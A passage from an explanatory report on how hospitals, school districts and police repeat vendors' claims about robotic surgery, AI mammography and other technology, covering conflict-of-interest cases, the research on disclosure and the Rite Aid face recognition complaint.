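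Jin, Ibrahim and colleagues (2011), in *Robotic Surgery Claims on United States Hospital Websites*, examined the websites of 400 randomly selected hospitals in June 2010. Schiavone, Kuo and colleagues (2012), in *The commercialization of robotic surgery*, looked at 432 hospitals with more than 200 beds and considered only gynaecological operations. In the table, every percentage below the second row is a share of the websites that promoted or described robotic surgery.

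| | Jin and colleagues | Schiavone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals examined | 400 | 432 |
| Promoted or described robotic surgery | 41% | 44.4% |
| Used the manufacturer's material | 73% (images or text) | 64.1% (images), 24.0% (text) |
| Identified what the robot was compared with | 2% | 47.9% |
| Mentioned risks or complications | 0% | 1.6% |

In the first study, 86% of the hospitals that described robotic surgery claimed it was clinically superior, and 32% claimed better control of cancer. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals oversell benefits of robotic surgery* reported that in the second study, 92% promised a shorter recovery and 88% promised less pain. Only about three of the 192 hospitals mentioned complications, and about seven mentioned cost.

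The most important omission is a comparison with laparoscopic, or keyhole, surgery, in which surgeons operate through small cuts without a robot. Patients usually recover from it faster than from open surgery. A hospital could truthfully promise "less pain" from robotic surgery if it meant less than after open surgery, but that wouldn't help a patient choose between keyhole surgery with and without a robot. MDedge, summarising the gynaecological research of the time, noted that many studies had found little or no benefit from robotic surgery over laparoscopy.

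The surgeon Martin Makary, who led the first study and became FDA commissioner in 2025, complained that hospitals had "outsourced patient education content to the device manufacturer" (WBUR, 2011). He told Live Science that the hospitals had not disclosed who wrote that content (*Despite Claims, No Evidence that Robotic Surgery Is Better Than Traditional*). He also expected later studies to show some benefit as the technology matured.

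He was partly right. *Robotics in Colorectal Surgery*, a 2016 review, still reported that robotic surgery cost more, took longer and had not proved superior in a number of trials. A 2020 study of Michigan hospitals, *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures*, concluded that for many common operations there was little or no evidence that the robot was safer or more effective. Since then, the REAL trial in China has found that rectal cancer returned locally less often after robotic surgery than after ordinary keyhole surgery. For early cervical cancer, the LACC trial found in 2018 that fewer women survived after keyhole surgery, some of it robotic, than after open surgery.

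In 2019 the FDA warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for preventing or treating cancer. When the agency reviewed the robots, it mostly looked at complications in the first 30 days after surgery. In the first study, nearly a third of the hospitals that described robotic surgery had therefore been promising patients a benefit that the FDA had not evaluated. The manufacturer would have taken a serious legal risk by advertising the same benefit.

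Neither website study measured whether patients believed the claims or chose differently because of them. Harvard Health's *Hospitals mislead patients about robotic surgery* noted that the share of prostate removals done with robots rose from 15% in 2004 to more than 80% in 2008, and inferred that the marketing was working. Marketing may have contributed, but surgeons also wanted to use the robots, and hospitals that had bought them needed to recover the cost. The studies also counted stock photographs as the manufacturer's material, although a photograph need not mislead anyone.

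Jason Wright, a co-author of the gynaecological study who had performed more than 70 robotic operations, was less critical than Makary. He told American Medical News (2012) that most of what hospitals said was "not outright lies" but might be incomplete, and that surgeons should supply the missing information when they ask for a patient's consent.

There is little sign that the studies led to lasting change. American Medical News pointed its readers to a nonbinding advisory from a society of hospital marketers. The FDA's warning was about operations, not websites. Rinehart and colleagues (2024) were still cataloguing doctors' online claims, this time about robotic knee replacements in five of the largest American cities.

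### What the FDA cleared and what companies advertise

Another kind of study compares manufacturers' marketing of AI devices with the FDA's records. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, identified 119 devices with substantial software among those the FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. For 15 of them (12.6%), the company's website advertised AI or used related terms such as "machine learning", but the FDA's summary did not mention AI and the agency had not put the device on its public list of AI devices. Companies marketed another eight with suggestive words such as "smart".

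The 12.6% figure understates the problem because 52 of the 119 devices it covers had no mention of AI in either their marketing or their FDA summaries. More than a fifth of the other 67 had a clear mismatch between the two. One was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system for measuring blood flow in the brain. Its manufacturer advertised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics", but the FDA's summary mentioned an algorithm and did not discuss AI.

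A mismatch does not prove that the FDA failed to review the software, because manufacturers word their summaries differently and some may write "algorithm" where others write "AI". Clark and colleagues did not suggest that the devices were unsafe. They checked only whether the two documents agreed about AI, so a company that advertised an exaggerated accuracy rate for a listed AI device would have passed.

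Hospitals often tell patients that a product is "FDA-cleared". The label is useful, but many patients will think it means more than it does. Under FDA rules, a company that suggests 510(k) clearance amounts to official approval is misbranding its device. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In three of those trials, the main question was whether patients lived longer, avoided serious illness or felt better. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some, but even several times as many would be a small share of the total.

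Nobody seems to have counted hospitals' claims about AI as thoroughly as the claims about robots. The closest study covers web pages and videos for patients about AI in cancer care, regardless of publisher. Only 33% of the web pages were rated high quality, according to Consultant360.

### AI mammograms for $40

Some American clinics now sell AI directly to patients. RadNet, a Los Angeles company that runs imaging centres, began offering an AI reading of mammograms in 2023. It first charged $60, then $40, and estimated that about 40% of women were paying for it, according to Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service*. Two other chains, Rayus and SimonMed, have started similar programmes, also for $40. Radiology Business' *Radiology practice SimonMed Imaging launches breast AI program charging $40 a pop* put the potential revenue of RadNet's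 AI business at more than $18 million, much of it from these fees.

In RadNet's Enhanced Breast Cancer Detection (EBCD) programme, software marks suspicious areas for the radiologist. If the radiologist finds nothing wrong but the software rates the mammogram as suspicious, a breast specialist looks at it too. RadNet owns DeepHealth, the company that makes the software.

RadNet's *EBCD* page tells patients, "Improved detection means improved outcomes." To show better detection, the company cites a reader study, in which radiologists interpret stored mammograms with and without the software. The Hospitalist reports that all 18 radiologists in such a study did better with the software. That is good evidence that it helps radiologists notice cancers, but researchers in a reader study don't follow the women whose mammograms were read to see whether they live longer.

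Huntington Health, a hospital in California, offers Enhanced Breast Cancer Detection (EBCD) and promises "unmatched accuracy". Its *EBCD Patient FAQ Sheet 2025* (2025) contains no comparison with other AI products to support this claim. The sheet also describes EBCD as FDA-cleared, although EBCD is a package of services. Applied Radiology's *Radiology Imaging Associates Launches AI-Powered Enhanced Breast Cancer Detection Program* lists the package's components, including the software, an extra review of suspicious scans, an assessment of lifetime cancer risk and a telephone line, and labels only the software "FDA-cleared".

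Huntington also tells patients that EBCD has helped radiologists detect "over 500 cancers at an earlier stage". It does not say where these patients were treated or how many of the cancers radiologists would have missed without the programme. Given the trial evidence below, over 500 extra cancers is plausible for a large national chain but not for one hospital. A patient reading the sheet in Huntington's waiting room could easily think the figure refers to Huntington alone.

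Other clinics can start from a template. A patient card for MammoScreen (2025), a rival product, begins "At [Practice], our mission is to provide the highest level of care" and has a box for the clinic's logo. It promises "two expert reviews", counting the software as one of the experts, and the detection of "up to 42%" of cancers a year before diagnosis, which gives patients only the best result. Clark and colleagues included MammoScreen among their examples of devices whose marketing matched their clearance, but patients can learn little about a device's accuracy from such a match.

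Doctors repeat the numbers as well. Sean Raj, SimonMed's chief medical officer, praised the accuracy of software from Lunit, a SimonMed supplier, in a written interview for AJMC's *AI-Enhanced Mammograms Reduce False-Negative Breast Cancer Screening Results*. The article reports an AUROC of 0.956 for the software. Raj also said that the improvements "translate into earlier cancer detection", which an AUROC cannot show.

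### What the trials found

DeepHealth's researchers presented the first results of the paid programme in December 2024. Among 747,604 women at ten practices, doctors found cancer 43% more often in those who paid than in those who did not. But women at higher risk were more likely to pay, so doctors would have found more cancer among those who paid even if the software did nothing. According to RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), the researchers attributed about half of the difference (21 percentage points) to the programme. Clinics also called back paying women for further tests 21% more often.

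The number changed as others repeated it. Radiology Business' *Women who pay for mammography AI see higher cancer detection rates* (2024) reported that women who paid were 21% more likely "to have their cancer detected" than women who did not. The measured gap in cancers found per woman screened was 43%. Nobody had measured what share of women with cancer had it detected, because that requires waiting to see which cancers the clinics missed.

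DeepHealth later published a better study, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026). It compared 370,692 mammograms from before five practices introduced the programme with 208,891 from afterwards. The practices applied the programme to every eligible woman, so the result could not be distorted by which women chose to pay for it. Radiologists found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with the programme and 4.6 without it, an increase of 21.6%. They also called back more women, 11.1% compared with 10.6%.

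For every 1,000 women, the programme found about one more cancer and led to about six more callbacks, five of which did not end in a cancer diagnosis. At $40 each, those women would pay $40,000 for the one extra cancer found. Many women would think that worth the price, but Huntington's sheet does not include these numbers or mention the extra callbacks. The sheet cites "over 500 cancers", but finding 500 extra cancers at this rate would take about half a million mammograms.

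Everyone who wrote the study was a DeepHealth employee, shareholder or consultant. They could not separate the effect of the software from that of the second radiologist, who reviewed 8% of the mammograms. They also lacked the follow-up data to report the stage of the cancers or how many the radiologists had missed, so the study cannot support a claim about finding cancer "at an earlier stage".

The strongest evidence comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which used another company's software and randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading work fell by 44%. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then reported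 on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These cancers are often aggressive, and good screening should leave few of them. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and false positives did not increase.

Women screened with AI in the trial had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 among women screened without it. The trial showed that AI was not substantially worse on this measure, which was its main aim, but the difference could easily have been chance, as the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* still had "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. That was true of the women in the trial, since 82 in the AI group had interval cancers and 93 in the other group did, but a hospital that quoted the headline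 would probably lead patients to expect the same for themselves.

The Swedish results also may not apply to American clinics. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, and AI let one of them skip most of the scans. The paid programmes in the United States instead add AI to a reading normally done by one radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review, warns that the software's accuracy varies so much between studies that a screening programme cannot assume average accuracy without testing the software locally. No trial has yet shown that AI screening reduces deaths from breast cancer.

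### Does the advertising help patients?

Hospitals can reasonably reply that patients cannot ask for a technology they have never heard of. American insurers generally do not pay for AI mammography, which RSNA suggests is probably slowing its adoption. Clinics also charged patients extra for 3D mammograms before insurers covered them. If AI finds more cancers, as the evidence increasingly suggests, a few years of enthusiastic advertising may do more good than harm.

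This is a strong argument for telling patients about the technology, but a weaker one for the claims hospitals have made. A clinic could report one extra cancer and six extra callbacks per 1,000 women in less space than Huntington uses to explain why insurers do not cover the fee. If few women bought the service after reading those numbers, the clinic would learn that its advertising had depended on omitting them.

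Wright's hope that a conversation with the surgeon would fill the gaps also applies poorly to mammograms. A patient normally meets her surgeon before an operation, but at a screening appointment she may meet only the technician who takes the images, and Huntington directs her questions to that technician. It adds that she can buy EBCD "at any time before you leave our center today". If Huntington published the same sheet in Europe, a regulator could ask whether leaving out the extra callbacks broke Article 7's rule on likely risks.

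Fast adoption also has drawbacks. American surgeons had largely switched to robots for prostate removal by 2008, before good trials could show what patients would gain. Sweden tested AI mammography within its public screening programme, and many of its regions have since begun using it without charging women. American clinics cannot copy this directly because they have no national programme to run the trial or cover the cost. However, five American practices managed to use the software for every eligible woman and measure the results.

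Charging a fee also limits who benefits. Amy Patel, a doctor interviewed for Diagnostic Imaging's *Could AI Deepen the Disparities with Breast Imaging Access?* (2026), worried that the lack of insurance cover could worsen health inequalities. When the five practices gave the programme to everyone, detection rose by 20% to 23% in every racial group that Louis and colleagues examined, and in women with and without dense breasts. A woman who cannot afford $40 would miss that gain, even if the clinic advertised it accurately.

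## Conflicts of interest between deployers and vendors

RadNet, which owns the company that makes its AI mammogram software, promises patients better outcomes from the service. Few deployers are tied this closely to a vendor, but many have some tie that the parents and patients reading their statements can rarely see.

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge on other people's behalf also has an interest that could sway the judgement, whether or not it does. A surgeon who takes fees from a robot maker may still describe the robot accurately, and an official with nothing to gain may repeat a false figure. But people who know about the fees will usually want more evidence before they believe the surgeon. A conflict also makes a claim of good faith less convincing, because an official who is taking a vendor's money has a reason not to ask how the vendor arrived at a figure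 such as 99%.

### Personal, institutional and reputational ties

A personal tie benefits an individual. For example, the vendor might pay a superintendent for consulting, fly her to a conference, sell shares to her or hire her after she leaves office.

An institutional tie benefits the organisation. A hospital may own part of a vendor or earn money by licensing patients' data to it. A school district may get a free pilot, or a discount for recommending the product to other districts. The official who writes to families may gain nothing from the arrangement and may not know about it.

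A reputational tie need not involve money. A police chief who persuaded the council to buy cameras will look foolish if they fail, so he has a reason to describe them favorably. Reputational ties are probably the most common of the three, since somebody has to argue for every purchase.

### What the rules cover

The FTC's Endorsement Guides cover ties between sellers and the people who endorse their products. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025), an endorser's connection to the seller must be disclosed clearly and conspicuously if it might affect the endorsement's credibility and the audience would not reasonably expect it. Connections can be business, family or personal. In an FTC example described by the law firm Proskauer, a doctor appears in an advertisement. Viewers would expect the company to pay her a reasonable fee, but not to give her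 a share of sales or part of the company, so the advertisement should disclose either arrangement.

In another example in the eCFR text, both a dermatologist and the drug company she endorses may be liable for hiding their relationship, even if the company's study proves that the product works. A true claim can still mislead people about who is making it. A statement can also be an endorsement when the speaker has no connection to the seller. In its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the Federal Trade Commission rejected a commenter's argument that a film critic's review, quoted in an advertisement, was not an endorsement because the critic had no tie to the film.

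If Evolv gave a school district a discount for a favourable review and printed the review in a brochure, Evolv would have to disclose the discount under the FTC's Endorsement Guides. There is no evidence that it made such a deal. The Guides apply much less clearly to the district's own letter to families, and the FTC probably has no power over the district anyway.

Federal employees face a ban on official endorsements rather than a duty to disclose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of public office for private gain* (2011) forbids them to use public office to endorse "any product, service or enterprise", whether or not anyone pays them. The current wording, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also covers an employee's title and authority. It makes exceptions for agencies with legal power to promote products and for certain official findings and awards. The director of a veterans' hospital could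 therefore report that it uses a particular sepsis model, but could not use her title to endorse the model in the vendor's advertisement.

The federal ban does not cover school superintendents or city police chiefs, who are subject to state and local ethics laws. Maryland forbids officials to use the prestige of their office for private gain, their own or someone else's. A prosecutor could argue that an official quoted praising a product in a vendor's press release breaks this rule, though an official who praised the product to reassure parents would have a good defense. States more often rely on disclosure forms. California requires officials to report outside income, gifts and investments every year on Form 700.

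In the United States, makers of drugs and medical devices report what they give to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals in Open Payments, a public database that anyone can search by a doctor's name. But the reporting law covers only companies whose products Medicare or similar public programmes pay for, so it may not cover a firm that sells software for summarising patients' notes. It also exempts discounts and the loan of a device for a trial of up to 90 days, which are two of the most likely ways for a vendor to win over a hospital.

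Federal research rules require scientists on projects funded by the Public Health Service to tell their institution about related financial interests, generally those above $5,000. The institution must then manage any conflict. When the government revised these rules in 2011, it considered covering institutions' own interests but left them out. A university may therefore have to manage the conflict of a researcher who holds $6,000 of a vendor's shares, even if the university itself owns millions of dollars' worth.

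| Tie | Rule most likely to apply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor pays a school or police official | State disclosure forms | The official may not file, and parents seldom look |
| A vendor pays a doctor | Open Payments | Software companies outside its definition |
| A hospital owns part of a vendor | Endorsement Guides, if the vendor advertises the hospital's praise | The hospital's interest under research rules |
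| A district gets a discount for recommending a product | Endorsement Guides, enforced against the vendor | The district's letters to its own families |
| An official later works for the vendor | State limits on former officials' jobs, where they exist | Jobs that begin after the waiting period |
| An official championed the purchase | None | Everything |

### Surgeons in an advertisement

On 19 January 2014, *The New York Times Magazine* ran a full-page advertisement for the da Vinci surgical robot. It showed twelve employees of the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago wearing white coats, with the words "We believe in da Vinci Surgery because our patients benefit." One of the twelve was an administrator, according to The Daily Illini's *University doctors under scrutiny for surgical robot ad* (2014).

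Intuitive Surgical paid for an advertisement for its surgical robot that featured the University of Illinois hospital. Paul Levy, a former hospital chief executive, drew attention to the advertisement on his blog. In a statement published in Levy (2014), *A letter from University of Illinois*, the university said that neither the hospital nor anyone pictured had been paid to appear.

Some of the surgeons had other ties to the company. Francesco Bianco had received about $16,000 in a year for watching operations at other hospitals that were learning to use the robot. He did this on six occasions, at $2,650 each, without the approval the university required. The chief of robotic surgery, Pier Giulianotti, had told the university in September that he had no outside activities to report. He later reported payments for teaching and consulting. He said he had received $2,000 in fees, had declared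 it to the state, and had misinterpreted the university's rules.

The university's review, which ProPublica reported, found that the team had acted "in good faith" but had broken university policies. Nobody had consulted the ethics office or asked the medical centre's chief operating officer for permission. Two doctors disclosed only after the advertisement ran that they had $5,000 or more in income from the company or investments in it. A third disclosed a smaller tie. All three had earlier reported no relationship. The university disciplined no one, and Intuitive suspended the advertisement at the university's request.

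The advertisement disclosed in a line at the bottom that the company had paid some of the surgeons for educational services, as ProPublica's *When a University Hospital Backs a Surgical Robot, Controversy Ensues* noted. It did not name those surgeons or give the amounts, so readers could not use the disclosure to judge any of them. The university could have used those details, but some of the surgeons had not supplied them.

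The hospital's own financial interest was much larger than Bianco's fees. It had spent $4.6 million on Intuitive's products in two and a half years. When the university approved the purchase of a da Vinci system in 2007, the hospital said it planned to invest further in the robot "to capture market share". The head of surgery wrote to two superiors that the advertisement would bring "a lot of free publicity", though critics might object to an industry campaign. Both replied that the visibility would be good for the programme. Forms on which doctors report their income would not have revealed the hospital's financial motive for promoting the robot to patients, even if every surgeon had completed them correctly.

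### A hospital with a share of the vendor

In February 2018 three insiders at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, launched Paige.AI with $25 million of venture capital. The company planned to build AI to help pathologists diagnose cancer from tissue slides. The hospital gave it exclusive use of an archive of 25 million slides and received about 9% of the company in return, according to an investigation by ProPublica and *The New York Times*. The NYS Science and Technology Law Center reported that the licence was for eight years.

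The founders were David Klimstra, chairman of the pathology department; Thomas Fuchs, head of a research laboratory; and Norman Selby, a member of the hospital board's executive committee. Three other board members invested. The hospital admitted that it had not obtained an independent valuation of the archive or invited competing bids. It had relied on some of the investors to set a value, with advice from hedge fund leaders on its board.

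Specialists in charity law questioned whether insiders had obtained the archive too cheaply, which could have led to tax penalties if they had. ProPublica's report did not establish that they had. No law required an independent valuation or competing bids. Hospital officials said they had acted properly. "We were desperate," said Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, and officials said board members had invested only after outsiders declined.

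The case shows how the conflict would arise, although Paige was years from having a finished product and no accuracy figure had yet been repeated to patients. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Paige.AI launches with $25M in funding, data license agreement*, Klimstra praised the technology as both the company's pathology director and the hospital's department chairman. The article gave both of his jobs but did not mention his shares in the company. If the hospital later told patients that Paige's software was the best available, the claim might well be true, but the hospital would also be promoting its own investment.

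The hospital said that all four board members with a stake would stay out of board decisions about the company. After reporters began asking questions, Klimstra promised to give up his shares. In January 2019, after a wider scandal over industry payments that its chief medical officer had not disclosed, the hospital barred its top executives from sitting on the boards of drug and health care companies. *Hospital execs, physicians re-evaluate corporate ties*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that other medical centres were also reconsidering their leaders' ties to industry.

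### Undisclosed consulting in Baltimore County

Dallas Dance ran the Baltimore County schools from 2012 to 2017. In December 2012, the school board followed his recommendation and approved a no-bid contract worth up to $875,000 for SUPES Academy to train school leaders. According to the Maryland State Prosecutor's *Indictment of Shaun Dallas Dance* (2018), Dance had negotiated the terms himself, and SUPES and a related company paid him about $90,000 over the following year.

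Maryland required Dance to file a yearly statement of his finances under oath. In some years he falsely stated that he had no outside income, or left out much of it. Mitchell (2018) reported in *Former Baltimore County Superintendent Pleads Guilty to Perjury Tied to Kickback Scheme* that he had earned nearly $147,000 in all from outside work. He pleaded guilty to four counts of perjury. The Maryland State Prosecutor's *Shaun Dallas Dance Sentenced* (2018) gives his sentence as five years in prison, all but six months suspended, then two years of probation and 700 hours of community service.

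Dance's case is the only one of the four that ended in a criminal conviction, and his crime was lying on his disclosure forms. He was not convicted of taking bribes or of misleading parents about a product, and SUPES sold training, not AI. If he had listed every payment truthfully, he might have faced trouble over the contract, but he could not have committed this perjury. Disclosure rules help prosecutors because it is far easier to prove that a form is false than to prove a corrupt motive.

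One of his smaller payers had closer ties to the school technology business. In 2015 he received $4,608 from the Educational Research and Development Institutes, a firm that arranged for school leaders to give companies feedback on their products. *The New York Times* later used thousands of pages of Baltimore County records to describe how technology companies court school officials, according to Education Next's *In the News*.

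Dance had a different kind of tie to his best-known project, the district's huge purchase of HP laptops. In Kelly (2014), *Baltimore County Public Schools Rolling Out 120,000 Notebooks for 1:1 Program*, he called the purchase "a culture shift" and praised the laptops' effect on teaching. The indictment does not list HP among the companies that paid him, but he had staked much of his reputation on the laptops. A disclosure form would not have recorded that interest, even if he had filled it out honestly.

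### "Ed" and the Los Angeles superintendent

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, unveiled Ed, a chatbot meant to guide families through their children's education. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, "heavily touted" the deal with Ed's maker, AllHere, according to the Associated Press article *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026). About three months later the district dropped AllHere, which went bankrupt.

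The district had signed a $6.2 million contract with AllHere on 1 July 2023, according to Seshadri, and lost about $3 million on the project. Blume (2026) reported in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* that the district switched Ed off before most families had used it. Carvalho promised a task force to find out what had gone wrong, but Education Week (2026) found no later public announcement about it.

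Much of the rest is allegation. Federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). The alleged victims were investors, not the district or its families.

Debra Kerr, a saleswoman, said AllHere never paid her a $630,000 commission, about a tenth of the contract's value, for closing the Los Angeles deal. She had known Carvalho since he ran Miami's schools, and her son, who worked for AllHere, had pitched the product to Los Angeles officials, according to The 74, as cited by Fortune (2026). The Miami Herald reported that she had also sold textbooks to the Miami district. Knowing a salesperson for a long time is not misconduct, and Carvalho denied any personal part in choosing AllHere.

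The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and Kerr's home, on 25 February 2026. The school board put Carvalho on leave two days later, and he resigned on 21 June. At that point prosecutors had charged neither of them and had not said publicly what they were investigating.

Letters published in August showed that the Los Angeles school board had been planning to vote on firing Alberto Carvalho. According to LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026), the board accused him of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and of attending dinners while the district was choosing a supplier. It also alleged that he left two dozen payments and gifts from several companies and organisations off his Form 700 between 2022 and 2024. EdSource (2026) had earlier relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that AllHere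 paid for a trip to the White House in 2023.

Carvalho's lawyers called the board's letter a "political hit job". They said he had never intentionally concealed income or gifts, that the events were public and part of his job, and that the district's own inquiries into AllHere had cleared him. The board raised its concerns after unanimously renewing his contract in September 2025, more than a year after Ed failed.

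Proving or disproving the allegations against Carvalho would not show whether what he told families about Ed was accurate. He had presented the chatbot as a landmark for the district, which gave him a strong reason to keep praising it whether or not its maker ever paid for him to fly.

### Police departments and their suppliers

Some vendors and police departments can both gain from the same exaggeration. In *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley and Yu (2026) argue that companies such as Flock and Axon want to show that their products lead to many arrests and convictions. These companies gain no marketing advantage when crime is low. A department defending its budget can use the same arrest and conviction figures, but the number of arrests does not show whether the police arrested the right people.

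Paying vendors by results makes the conflict worse. When American cities first installed red-light cameras, the vendors often took a cut of the fines. Critics alleged that cameras were placed where they would earn the most and that shortened yellow lights caught more drivers. A city that shared the fines had a financial reason to tell residents that the cameras were there for safety.

The white paper also describes how police departments could come to depend on a vendor. Axon and Flock both hope to supply an "operating system" for policing, which would combine cameras, drones, emergency calls and records. A department that ran on one company's system would find that company expensive to leave and awkward to criticise. Flock controls its cameras through its own servers, and Stanley and Yu write that this has let it keep the research company IPVM from testing them. As a result, a police chief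 who repeats Flock's claims may have no outside test to check them against.

The ACLU campaigns against mass surveillance, and several of the dangers its paper describes are predictions. The paper focuses on companies' incentives rather than police chiefs' private finances, but one of its remedies, a law requiring police to get the elected council's permission before deploying surveillance technology, would help with both. The council could ask who paid for the chief's last conference, though it could also end up relying on the vendor's talking points, as Louisville's school board did.

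### Does disclosure help?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let the audience decide. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by asking participants to guess how much money was in jars of coins after a brief look from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the participants with advisers paid for high guesses learned about the conflict.

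Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the conflict was secret and $24 when they had to disclose it. Guessers discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their average guess rose from about $17 to $18. The researchers suggested that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and also expected guessers to discount their advice.

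Cain and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Ismayilov and Potters did not find it in their 2013 experiment, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. Sah (2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased where professional norms put the client first, as in medicine, apparently because it reminded advisers of their duty. This result is encouraging for hospitals, and perhaps for schools.

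Disclosure may also have unexpected effects on the people who receive it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted a conflicted adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice, since refusing would imply that they thought the adviser corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private, as a parent can when reading a letter at home but a patient cannot when a surgeon mentions his consulting fees. In a field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) found that patients learned about their doctors' ties to industry from letters, but their trust in the doctors barely changed.

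These results are evidence against relying on the audience to correct for a conflict of interest. A parent who learns that the vendor paid for the superintendent's flight still doesn't know whether to believe 99%, 95% or nothing. The results are much weaker evidence against disclosure itself, which may help most by discouraging people from accepting conflicts in the first place. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A superintendent who knew her next letter to families would mention the flight might decline the ticket.

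### Recusal, prohibition and hospitals that build their own tools

Recusal, in which an official stays out of decisions about the vendor, works well when one person has the tie and others can take over. If a superintendent once consulted for a camera company, her deputy can judge the cameras and write to parents, though a deputy who reports to her is not fully independent. Recusal doesn't remove the conflict when the institution itself has the tie. Memorial Sloan Kettering's four board members could recuse themselves, but everyone left to decide still represented a hospital that owned about 9% of the company.

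A prohibition is simpler to enforce, and it can restrict what is published without banning the relationship with the vendor. Johns Hopkins forbids material from industry on its websites, according to Medical Xpress' *Hospitals misleading patients about benefits of robotic surgery, study suggests* (2011). Its surgeons can still work with a robot's maker, but the maker cannot write the web pages that patients read. The federal ban on endorsements is similarly simple to enforce because nobody has to work out whether a particular official had a motive to exaggerate.

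Banning ties between hospitals and vendors has greater drawbacks. Hospitals that help to build a tool often know it best, because their doctors have seen early versions fail and may be the only people outside the company who understand why. Intuitive said something similar about the Illinois surgeons, that people who use its technology see the results "firsthand". Gregory Raskin, who ran technology development at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said that diagnostic AI was "incredibly expensive" to create and needed outside money. If hospitals could never share in the profits, some useful tools would probably never be built.

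The argument is right about expertise but is weaker support for public claims. A surgeon who has done hundreds of robotic operations knows how the robot handles, but not how the same patients would have fared without it. Researchers with conflicts of interest can produce good evidence on such questions. DeepHealth's staff and consultants reported that its AI mammograms led to more callbacks as well as more detected cancers. They did so in a study with a stated method that outsiders could criticise, while a hospital's web page offers patients no such protection.

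A co-developing hospital could therefore let its inventors explain how the tool works, but assign people who own no part of it and do not report to the inventors to measure its performance. They should also approve any accuracy figure the hospital gives to patients. The same division would help with reputational ties, which disclosure forms do not record and a law could not sensibly ban. For example, the official who fought for the cameras could still announce their arrival, while someone who did not choose them would decide what the district may say about how well they work.

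## The duty to check before deploying and before speaking

An official who did not choose the cameras can approve an accuracy figure only if somebody has evidence for it. Whether the district must have any evidence depends on two separate duties: to test a product before using it on people, and to have evidence before describing the product to them.

### Why one check does not cover both

Suppose a school district tests new cameras for a month before relying on them. The cameras raise few false alarms and spot a replica gun in most of the staged tests, so the district reasonably decides to use them. If the superintendent then copies "99% accuracy" from the brochure into his letter, he has met the duty to check before deploying but not the duty to check before speaking, because the tests justified using the cameras but fell far short of showing 99% accuracy.

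Conversely, a hospital could describe its software accurately but deploy it carelessly. It might correctly tell patients that a study at four other health systems found its sepsis software good at ranking patients by risk. But if it then used another hospital's alarm threshold, the software could overwhelm its nurses with false alerts.

The duty to check a product before deploying it differs from the duty to check claims about it before repeating them. The decision to deploy depends partly on the alternatives, since a mediocre scanner may be better than none, but the alternatives have no bearing on whether a claim about the product is true. A deployer can also avoid the duty to check claims by making none, but an untested product is just as risky for the people it is used on.

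### Rite Aid's hidden cameras

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. It did not tell customers about the system, and it instructed staff not to reveal it to them or the media. The FTC (2023) described these practices in a complaint to a federal court in Pennsylvania.

Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they built a database of at least tens of thousands of suspects. Many of the photographs were blurry or badly lit. The software compared the photographs with the face of everyone who walked in. If the similarity score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones. The alert usually left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. For most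 people in the database, employees were instructed to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

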